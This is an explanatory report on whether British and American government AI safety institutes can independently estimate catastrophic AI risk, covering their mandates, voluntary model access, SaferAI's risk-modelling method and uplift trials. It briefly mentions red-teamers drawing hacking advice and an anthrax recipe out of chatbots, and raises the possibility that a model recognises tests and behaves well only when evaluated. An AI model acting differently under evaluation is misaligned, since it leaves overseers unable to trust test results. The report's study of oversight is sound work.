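# Whether government AI safety institutes can produce their own estimates of catastrophic AI risk

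## What the institutes are and what counts as an independent risk estimate

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test the most advanced AI models and study the harm those models could do. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the same week of November 2023. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both countries belong to an international network of such bodies, along with seven other countries and the European Union.

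Neither AISI nor the US centre is a regulator. Both depend largely on AI companies agreeing to let them see models before release, and both publish at least some of what they find. Those findings mostly concern what a model can do, rather than how likely it is to help cause a catastrophe. A government would need more than a good test to estimate that likelihood without taking a company's word for it.

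### Origins and names

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the prime minister and the technology secretary had announced in April 2023. The government made the team permanent on 2 November 2023, at the end of the first international AI Safety Summit, and announced the change in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, gave it the tasks of testing models, carrying out basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Early tests would cover abilities useful for cybercrime or weapons, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, in which human overseers can no longer constrain a system. The paper says the institute is "not a regulator", takes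 no responsibility for release decisions and sets no pass mark for its tests. It also concedes that evaluations might have fundamental limitations as a way of assessing risk. The institute would supply information to the Central AI Risk Function, a separate body that already existed in the same department.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that "Security" would replace "Safety" in the institute's name. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. How much this changed is debatable. Kyle said that the work would stay the same, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus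 had been on security from the start, but the 2023 list of things to test had included bias. The priorities in the 2025 announcement do not include loss of control, but AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, still covers AI systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight.

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. The Department of Commerce (2023) linked the institute to an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed earlier that week, and asked it to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models.

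On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Its staff would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. The word "demonstrable" is hard to apply to catastrophes that have never happened, because a test can show that a model gives useful help with a pathogen but not that an epidemic would follow. Loss of control, which the British founding paper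 names, is not among the American examples, although the words "such as" mean it is not excluded.

The centre's present name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump told federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By October the centre was using the new name in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide it wrote with two federal security agencies. Its tasks hardly changed. The list on its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

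Agreements with developers are still voluntary on that list. Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, but it does not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

The two bodies meet their counterparts in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations. Members have run tests together, including one of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, described in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).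 In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the Network's name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's first guide to best practice was ready when members met in Seoul in July 2026, and that guidance with more attention to AI agents is due next. The first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that a computer can grade, most of them tests of capability, and does not cover how to interpret the results. The members have therefore agreed on how to run one common kind of test, but have not yet published an agreed method for judging danger from the scores.

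### What a risk estimate is

A risk estimate gives the probability of a defined harm over a defined period, along with the harm's severity and the uncertainty in the figure. An invented example is a probability of between 1 and 4 per cent that, within the next three years, criminals using AI will black out a million or more British homes for a week. The period is needed to compare the figure with other risks and to check it afterwards. The number of homes shows how severe the harm would be, and the range shows how uncertain the estimators are. A rough estimate can still be useful, as long as it is about an event in the world.

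Much of what governments and companies publish on AI danger takes a different form, such as capability scores, which record how well a model did on a set of tasks under set conditions. In July 2026, for example, AISI reported on the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can learn from this gap roughly how long it has before an ability spreads beyond any company's control, but not how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do.

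A finding that a model has crossed a developer's threshold is different from an estimate of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, has a "Critical" level at which the company must put stronger safeguards in place. If testers conclude that a new model has reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, they have placed it in a category that OpenAI designed, and the company knows which of its rules apply. The chance of a disaster might still be high or low, depending on who can use the model and how well the safeguards hold.

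The UK government has also warned of the risk in words, writing in its 2023 founding paper for the institute that some experts feared humanity could lose control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". That warning gives a severity but no likelihood. A minister gave the reason in a statement to Parliament on 24 February 2025, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces. The government did not yet know the full extent of the risks, which might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

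Two kinds of measurement come closer to an estimate. An uplift study compares people's success at a harmful task with and without a model's help. A propensity test counts how often a model takes a harmful or unauthorised action when it has the chance. Both produce rates that apply only to the volunteers and task studied, or to the simulated opportunity. These rates are easy to mistake for probabilities of harm, which also require an estimate of how often the real situation will arise. The Network's guide covers neither kind of measurement. In the United States, NIST opened a draft on uplift studies to public comment on 24 November 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Comments are due by 22 February 2027, so official American practice on uplift studies is still unsettled.

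AISI's researchers are aware of the gap. Their agenda includes developing frameworks that relate cyber test results to real-world risk in a form risk assessors can use.

### Degrees of independence

"Independent" has more than one meaning. When the UK government founded its institute, it spoke of evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", and a team of civil servants with no stake in a company's sales meets that standard. In a stricter sense, an estimate is independent if the institute can choose the scenarios, gather the evidence, make the judgement and publish the result without the developer's agreement. An institute free of commercial pressure still fails this stricter test if it sees only what a company chooses to show it.

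In the least independent form of assessment, officials review an estimate that the developer has made. They question the people who wrote it and judge whether the reasoning holds. This can catch mistakes, but the reviewers still depend on the company's choice of scenarios and its data. The UK government observed in 2023 that most testing of advanced models took place inside the leading companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. A developer's estimate is open to doubt because the company gains from releasing the model. It may still be the best informed estimate available, because only the company sees the training records, the unreleased versions and the full traffic of its users.

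Officials have more independence when they run their own tests using access that the developer grants. AISI and the US centre mostly work this way with closed models. They can choose the tasks and score the answers themselves, but the company can decide when they see the model, which version they get and for how long. Voluntary cooperation can also give testers more information. AISI says its collaborations have given it early access to leading models and "privileged access to their development approaches", and a company that shares willingly may explain things that a company under orders would not. In its research agenda, AISI calls itself an "independent technical partner to labs". It is difficult to be both independent and a partner when access is voluntary, because testers know that a company that dislikes a finding can offer less access next time.

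The strongest form of independent estimate is one that an agency builds on evidence it can compel. The agency chooses which harms to study, demands the relevant models and records, and publishes without asking the developer. Voluntary agreements don't give AISI or the US centre these powers. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since testers can download them without permission. But downloading a model doesn't show testers how other people use their copies, and the developer may know no more about that than the government does.

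### What an independent estimate requires

To produce its own estimate of catastrophic AI risk, an agency would need staff, compute, access to models, information about their safeguards and use, a legal mandate, and freedom to publish.

The staff must include machine-learning researchers and people who understand how attackers work, how pathogens spread and how to quantify the risk of rare events. Some staff need security clearance. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national-security questions, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

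A shortage of compute, the processing power models run on, can distort test results without anyone noticing. In mid-2026 AISI reported that standard tests cap how much compute an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changed both the agent's measured ability and how fast the frontier seemed to advance. A tester without enough compute for long runs may therefore underestimate a model's ability.

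Evaluators need access to the strongest version of a model, and they need it before release if their estimate is to bear on the release. They also need enough time and freedom to draw out the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. The Network's guide warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to miss abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings.

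Information about safeguards and use is harder to get, because little of it is in the model. Two equally capable models could pose very different risks if an amateur can defeat one model's filters in an afternoon while the other's hold for months. The risk also depends on how many people are already attempting something harmful. Much of this information is in company logs. AISI's agenda includes a plan to work with developers and law enforcement to analyse usage data for criminal prompts, but under a voluntary arrangement this requires the developers' consent.

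A legal mandate combines the power to demand evidence with an instruction to turn that evidence into an estimate. The instruction is easy to overlook, but without it, an agency with strong powers could spend all its time checking whether companies had filed the right documents.

An institute may not be free to publish for several reasons, some of them good. AISI states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. That is sensible for research on weapons, but it makes a probability harder to check. Canada's institute has proposed a compromise. In AISI's summary, evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method, and withhold only details that would help an attacker or spoil the test. An institute's own government can also apply pressure. A June 2026 letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June under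 the headline "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Even if no company can veto publication, an agency might still need permission from a minister or president to publish its estimate.

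## How a test result becomes a probability of harm

Even with enough staff, access and legal powers, an agency would still need a method for turning test scores into a probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a formula from earlier work by Wisakanto and colleagues that calculates the probability of a harmful event by multiplying the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse leads to harm. Testing a model's abilities provides evidence about only the first of these probabilities.

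Murray and his co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation. Their method, published in December 2025, is one of the first systematic attempts to estimate all the missing quantities.

### The arithmetic of an attack

For harm that people cause on purpose, the SaferAI method multiplies four factors:

Yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

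Suppose criminal gangs attack small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The calculation might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Factor (all numbers invented) | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 75 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per gang per year | 40 | 60 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | £200,000 | £250,000 | 1.25 times |
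| Yearly harm | £20 million | £90 million | 4.5 times |

The yearly harm rises four and a half times, although no single factor doubles. A test of hacking ability is mostly evidence about the chance of success. An analyst who changed only that factor would estimate £32 million and miss most of the increase.

An insurer can use an expected yearly loss, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires a scenario that fixes the severity in advance. The analyst then works out the chance of at least one success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three groups each try once a year to black out a million British homes for a week, and each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one such blackout in a year is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5 per cent. If AI raises the number of groups to six and the chance per attempt to 1 per cent, the result is 1 − 0.99⁶, or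 about 6 per cent. The calculation is no harder than the one for ransomware, but the inputs are much harder to find because there is no record of past successes from which to work out a success rate.

### The six steps

SaferAI's method starts with choosing scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack, which would give 560 combinations using Murray and colleagues' lists for cyberattacks. They keep the combinations they judge most important, based on history, plausibility and how useful AI is likely to be. This favours kinds of attack that have happened before. The paper acknowledges this, but argues that entirely new kinds of attack probably account for little of the risk over the next 12 months. That defence is reasonable for a study of ordinary cybercrime but weaker for a study of catastrophe, since many of the worst scenarios have no precedent.

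In the second step, the analysts split each scenario into parameters that an expert can estimate. They divide the chance of success most finely. For cyberattacks, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and extracting data. An attack fails if any necessary tactic fails, so the analysts multiply the tactics' probabilities of success, each conditional on success so far. If an attack needs five tactics, an 80 per cent chance at each gives the attacker a 33 per cent chance overall, and a 90 per cent chance at each gives 59 per cent. A small gain from AI at every tactic can therefore nearly double the success rate. Finer division makes each question easier to answer and shows where attackers get stuck, but it also leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for, perhaps unconsciously, in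 a single overall estimate.

The third step is to estimate a baseline value for each parameter, assuming attackers make no significant use of AI. The team draws mostly on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test one reviewer, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities he had to check, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with unusually good records.

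For the fourth step, the analysts choose indicators they can measure because they lack data on how often criminals who use AI succeed. The SaferAI team considered two dozen cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and kept two, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Benchmarks are cheap to run and work on any model. However, neither of these two measures how well a model can deceive people, although the scenarios include phishing, which depends on deception.

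In the fifth step, experts estimate the real-world risk that benchmark performance implies. The analysts pick about five tasks of rising difficulty and ask, for example, how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had full access to a model that could reliably solve tasks up to that level. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers with skilled forecasters, who question their reasoning, and estimate again in private. Risk analysts call this a modified Delphi process. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field, and there are few such people.

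In the last step, the analysts combine the answers. They fit a probability curve to each estimate. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every parameter from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible totals, which the analysts use to estimate the chance that yearly damage will exceed a given amount.

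No formula converts the benchmark score into a probability of harm. The fifth step depends on human judgement, so the independence of the estimate depends partly on who chooses the experts and what those experts are allowed to see. A government institute could appoint its own experts, including people with security clearance, without asking any developer.

### What the cyber models produced

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and each had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet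 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the model's figures for implausible ones.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected yearly harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase from existing AI. The main driver among the four factors varied by scenario. In some, AI mostly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mostly made attacks more effective or more damaging.

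Expected harm fell in the remaining two, espionage by top-tier states and ransomware against large firms. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers also found that part of the drop came from how Claude handled uncertainty. It often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed the rare, very high values that pull up an average.

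The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between estimates from human experts and from Claude. Their probabilities differed by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. On quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, Claude's figures were up to 70 per cent lower. When the team combined the estimates, the experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times Claude's, even though both had used the same scenario and formula. An institute that used AI to save on experts could therefore publish a much lower estimate without having learned anything new about the threat.

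The experts' ranges were wide. The mean of the human distribution was above its 75th percentile, so a minority of very high values was pulling it up, and the upper tail grew heavier as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should if they take disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied across experts from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One participant's with-AI figure was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

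The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and the "current" AI in its results is now more than a year old. The team also assumes that attackers can use all of a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting round the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. The results therefore do not show how much a company's filters and account checks reduce the harm.

### How errors multiply

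Benchmark results contain some error before any modelling begins, and NIST has complained that some presentations of them leave out error bars and other basic expressions of uncertainty. The multiplication during modelling introduces larger errors.

In the invented ransomware example, suppose the analysts know each of the four figures only to within a factor of 3, so that the 75 gangs could be as few as 25 or as many as 225. If all four figures are too low by a factor of 3, the true harm is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times the estimate, and if all four are too high by that much, it is 1/81 of the estimate. The harm estimated at £90 million could therefore be anywhere from about £1.1 million to £7.3 billion, a range too wide to use in planning a budget.

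The errors in the factors will rarely all point the same way, and if they are independent, some will cancel. If they are also lognormal, with each estimate as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, the squares of their spreads add on a logarithmic scale. Four equal spreads then combine into one that is √4 = 2 times as wide. Doubling a distance on a logarithmic scale squares the factor, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3² = 9. The range is now £10 million to £810 million.

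These errors are probably correlated, though, because an expert who overrates AI is likely to overrate its effect on the number of attackers, their success and the damage. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the factor rises from 9 to about 32. SaferAI's simulation draws all the values in a run from the same expert, partly to preserve these correlations.

A wide range also raises the mean. If the factor-of-9 range covers 90 per cent of the probability, the mean is about 2.4 times the median. An institute could honestly report either, so it needs to state which.

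The comparison between harm with and without AI is more reliable than either total, because many errors affect both totals. If the analysts have put the damage per attack three times too low throughout, both totals are wrong by the same factor and the 4.5-fold increase still holds. So the analysts may be able to tell that AI makes a difference even though the £20 million of harm without AI lies inside the range of £10 million to £810 million with AI. An institute might therefore be fairly confident that a model multiplies a risk several times over, and have little idea how large the risk was to begin with. It could then rank models by danger but not decide whether the danger is tolerable.

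The formula also treats its factors as separate, although people's reactions connect them. Murray and colleagues point out that more attackers would probably try if attacks became more likely to succeed, an effect their models don't measure. Defenders may also spend more on security as losses mount. An institute could instead ask experts to estimate the total yearly damage directly, taking such reactions into account, but nobody could then see how they had done so or whether they had all imagined the same attack. It would make sense to ask both ways and investigate any large gap between the answers.

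The method's most serious limitation for catastrophic risk is its treatment of rare, extreme outcomes. The ranges that SaferAI collects describe experts' uncertainty about an average, not the full variation between events. When a few events cause most of the harm, as in pandemics and wars, the method probably underestimates the total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

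### Measuring uplift in trials with people

A benchmark usually tests a model on its own, but in most misuse scenarios a person is using it. Uplift studies therefore test the person and the model together and compare the results with what NAAIMES (2026), the international network of institutes, calls a "status quo", such as the internet.

In a typical design, researchers recruit people with a defined level of skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the AI model, and the other can use only the ordinary tools. Both get the same task and time limit, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't.

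Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it (invented numbers again). The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points. With 40 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from just below zero to about 31 points, so the researchers could not rule out that the model made no difference. People with relevant skills are expensive to recruit, so the size of a trial depends partly on its budget.

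*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out four kinds of validity for judging such trials, borrowed from older experimental sciences. The statistics must support the conclusion, access to AI must have caused the difference in results, the task must represent the ability in question, and the finding must carry over to other people and settings. A fifth principle covers transparency, repeatability and verification. In trials on catastrophic harm, the task and the setting are the hardest to get right. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills. Results from a student working for an afternoon may also be a poor guide to what a determined group could do in a year.

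Trials also go out of date quickly, because each one applies to a particular model. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), a RAND report based on interviews with 16 practitioners, lists standard task libraries and version-controlled test infrastructure among the emerging solutions. These would make it easier to repeat a trial with a new model and to know that only the model had changed.

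If NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies, Special Publication 2400-801, leads to a common method, institutes will find it easier to compare trials by different laboratories.

The uplift is only one input to an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti that starts from a hypothetical trial result: AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. A trial can measure the 10-point increase, but not how many people with that training want to start an epidemic or whether the police would catch them first.

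### Who holds the evidence

An institute can produce some of these inputs itself. Others belong to intelligence agencies, to victims of past attacks or to the developer.

| Part of the estimate | Evidence needed | Who holds most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Past attacks, attackers' aims and plans | Intelligence agencies and police; the institute can also use public reports |
| Baseline without AI | Numbers of attackers and attempts, including failures | Intelligence agencies, police, security companies, victims |
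| Model ability | Benchmarks and simulated attacks | The institute, if it has access; only the developer for models it has not shared |
| Uplift to users | Trials with people | Whoever runs the trials, which can be the institute |
| Attempts to misuse AI | Misuse logs and account records | The developer |
| Safeguards | How often filters and account checks stop real misuse | The developer; the institute can test them with permission |
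| Use inside the company | What unreleased models may do, and what they have done | The developer |
| Damage per success | Losses, casualties, cost of recovery | Victims, insurers, other government departments |

Public data are scarce even for ordinary cybercrime. Murray and colleagues found when building their baselines that attackers publish very little, mostly about their successes. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can't report attacks they never noticed. Data on success rates for each stage of an attack, broken down by type of attacker and defender, are rare. Murray and colleagues would like access to a less public dataset, such as one based on incidents recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its security company, Mandiant. Google is also a leading AI developer, so a company under assessment holds useful evidence about attackers as well as about its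 own models.

Governments have only begun to organise the sharing of such records. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information as future work. It also lists the need to clarify the responsibilities of those who develop, deploy and use the models.

A developer's logs would not be enough either, because they show who tried to misuse that company's service but not who used a competitor's model or ran an open-weight one at home. Intelligence agencies may know that a group is planning an attack without knowing which model it uses. A government is in some ways better placed than any company to combine these logs with intelligence, provided that the developer shares them.

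Without the developer's part, an institute can still estimate the harm that would follow if attackers had full use of a model, as SaferAI did. This assumption is often nearly true for open-weight models, but for a closed model it usually overstates the present risk because it ignores the safeguards. A warning based on it would be independent, but less useful for deciding whether the developer may release the model.

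The gap is wider for loss of control. Murray and colleagues note that these scenarios have no baseline, since the harm could not occur without AI. There may be no outside attacker for an intelligence agency to watch, and much of the relevant evidence would be about what models do inside the company that built them.

### The objection to false precision

If an institute announced a 2 per cent yearly chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe, a critic could object that the figure looks like a measurement but comes from a few experts' guesses about something that has never happened. The critic could also object that officials would repeat the 2 per cent and forget the range around it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that risk models are difficult to validate because data on actual harm from AI is scarce. Touzet and colleagues accept that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate, and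 that many organisations use descriptive categories instead.

SaferAI argues that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly damage doesn't change, the analysts have reason to think they made a mistake and can look for it. An official who wrote that the risk would rise "significantly" can defend that sentence whatever happens. Numbers also help experts find out where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may have very different estimates of the number of attackers, and neither will know until they write them down.

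This is convincing for ransomware, because there are thousands of attacks to count, but only partly convincing for a catastrophe. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, the probability of ten years without one is about 82 per cent. If it is 10 per cent a year, the probability is still about 35 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore do little to settle which figure is right, and a government could not wait that long anyway.

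The parts of the estimate are easier to check. Within a year or two an institute could find out whether attempts had risen as predicted, which stages of an attack still stopped people, and whether novices in new trials did as well as the experts expected. It could also avoid some false precision by publishing a range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year. A range that wide would reflect how little anyone knows but still rule out an estimate of 1 in 10.

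A minister who lets a model's release go ahead, or decides not to seek powers to stop it, has in effect treated the risk as acceptable, even if the institute has refused to give a number. A published figure lets other people question that decision, but only if the institute also publishes the scenarios, the ranges and the experts' reasons. Critics could fairly accuse an institute of false precision if it published only a percentage.

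## The UK AI Security Institute: staff, money, compute and voluntary access

AISI could probably afford to produce its own estimate of catastrophic AI risk. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, says Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It is less clear that AISI could get the evidence, because it has no legal right to test models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly launched new models without letting it test them first.

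### Money, staff and compute

In mid-2026 AISI reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. A *New York Times* profile from May, also published in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the government's total backing at £360 million. That is about five and a half times the annual figure, so it probably covers several years' budgets. The US centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

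AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year. Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty". Paying 100 technical staff the maximum salary would cost £14.5 million a year, or 22 per cent of AISI's budget, before pensions and employer's taxes. The budget also has to cover other staff, research and equipment, but AISI could probably afford more people at its own rates. It can't match the companies' pay, so it depends on specialists who will accept a large pay cut, and they may not accept it for long.

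The modelling would not cost much by comparison. One scenario in the SaferAI method takes up to a month of part-time expert work, and AISI could pay for dozens of those each year. But the work would be new to the institute. AISI's listed research questions include how much AI systems can assist with cyberattacks, how effective current safeguards are and how reliably systems behave as intended, but not how likely a catastrophe is. A team estimating that likelihood would also compete for the same scarce people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

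AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing through the UK's AI Research Resource and its programme to build an exascale supercomputer. That figure is the value of all the computing, not of AISI's share. These machines are most useful for running open-weight models and for the institute's own experiments. A closed model normally runs on its developer's machines, so the developer has some control over how long and how intensively testers can use it. That control can affect test results, because AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when the limit on compute is raised.

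AISI can get some of the evidence from Britain's national security agencies, which it already works with. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, said in October 2026 that rogue actors were interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Officials could use classified intelligence about such actors to choose scenarios and estimate the number of attackers. SaferAI's researchers had to do this largely from public records.

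### Leadership and place in government

AISI's leadership changed during 2026. In May its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. By 13 October Henry de Zoete was director, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors at the end of November. AISI listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in mid-2026, but he appeared on the October witness list as co-founder and chief scientist of another organisation, Resolution.

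Several of AISI's senior people came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to remove the conflict of interest. He gave up a great deal of money, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and its valuation was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Ties to friends and former colleagues at a company are harder to remove. But an institute that hired nobody from the leading developers would have few people who knew how such models are built.

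The government abolished AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in 2026. AISI now appears to answer mainly to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, gave evidence to MPs alongside de Zoete in October, and her department issued that month's announcement about AISI's tests. An official from the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade sat on the same panel, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds a post in both departments. AISI's website still named the abolished department at the end of November.

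This move may have brought AISI closer to the people who would act on a risk estimate and to those with the most reason to worry about how the public would react to it.

### What developers give AISI

AISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its staff test the companies' models before and after release, report what they find and often retest after the company has tried to fix any problems. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that simulates attacks on AI systems, told the *New York Times* that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". His team had recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Developers therefore get free expert testing, which gives them a good reason to cooperate even without a law.

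To estimate the present risk from a model, testers need access to two versions of it. They want a copy without safeguards to find out what the model can do, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. AISI used such a copy in its December 2026 cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers also need the version that the public will use, with its filters switched on, to find out how well the safeguards work.

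Accounts differ on how much AISI learns about the companies' work. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to developers' approaches, but the *New York Times* reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if a company explains its safety procedures but keeps its training data and methods to itself. The missing information would affect a risk estimate, because a model's score may exaggerate its ability if it was trained on similar tasks. A model may also have learned in training to recognise tests, in which case its good behaviour in AISI's tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

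AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. The *New York Times* reporter watched four of its experts trick a chatbot into giving a recipe for anthrax, and agreed not to name the chatbot. The secrecy was sensible, but readers could not tell whether the developer had since fixed the chatbot or whether rival products were any safer. AISI can publish quickly when it chooses to. In April 2026 it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model.

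### The models AISI did not get

Voluntary access had problems from early on. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found in a 2024 report that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, because it considered refusal a breach of the agreement companies made at the 2023 summit.

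The September 2026 dispute was more serious. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. De Zoete publicly acknowledged the lack of access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI had reportedly not received these models either.

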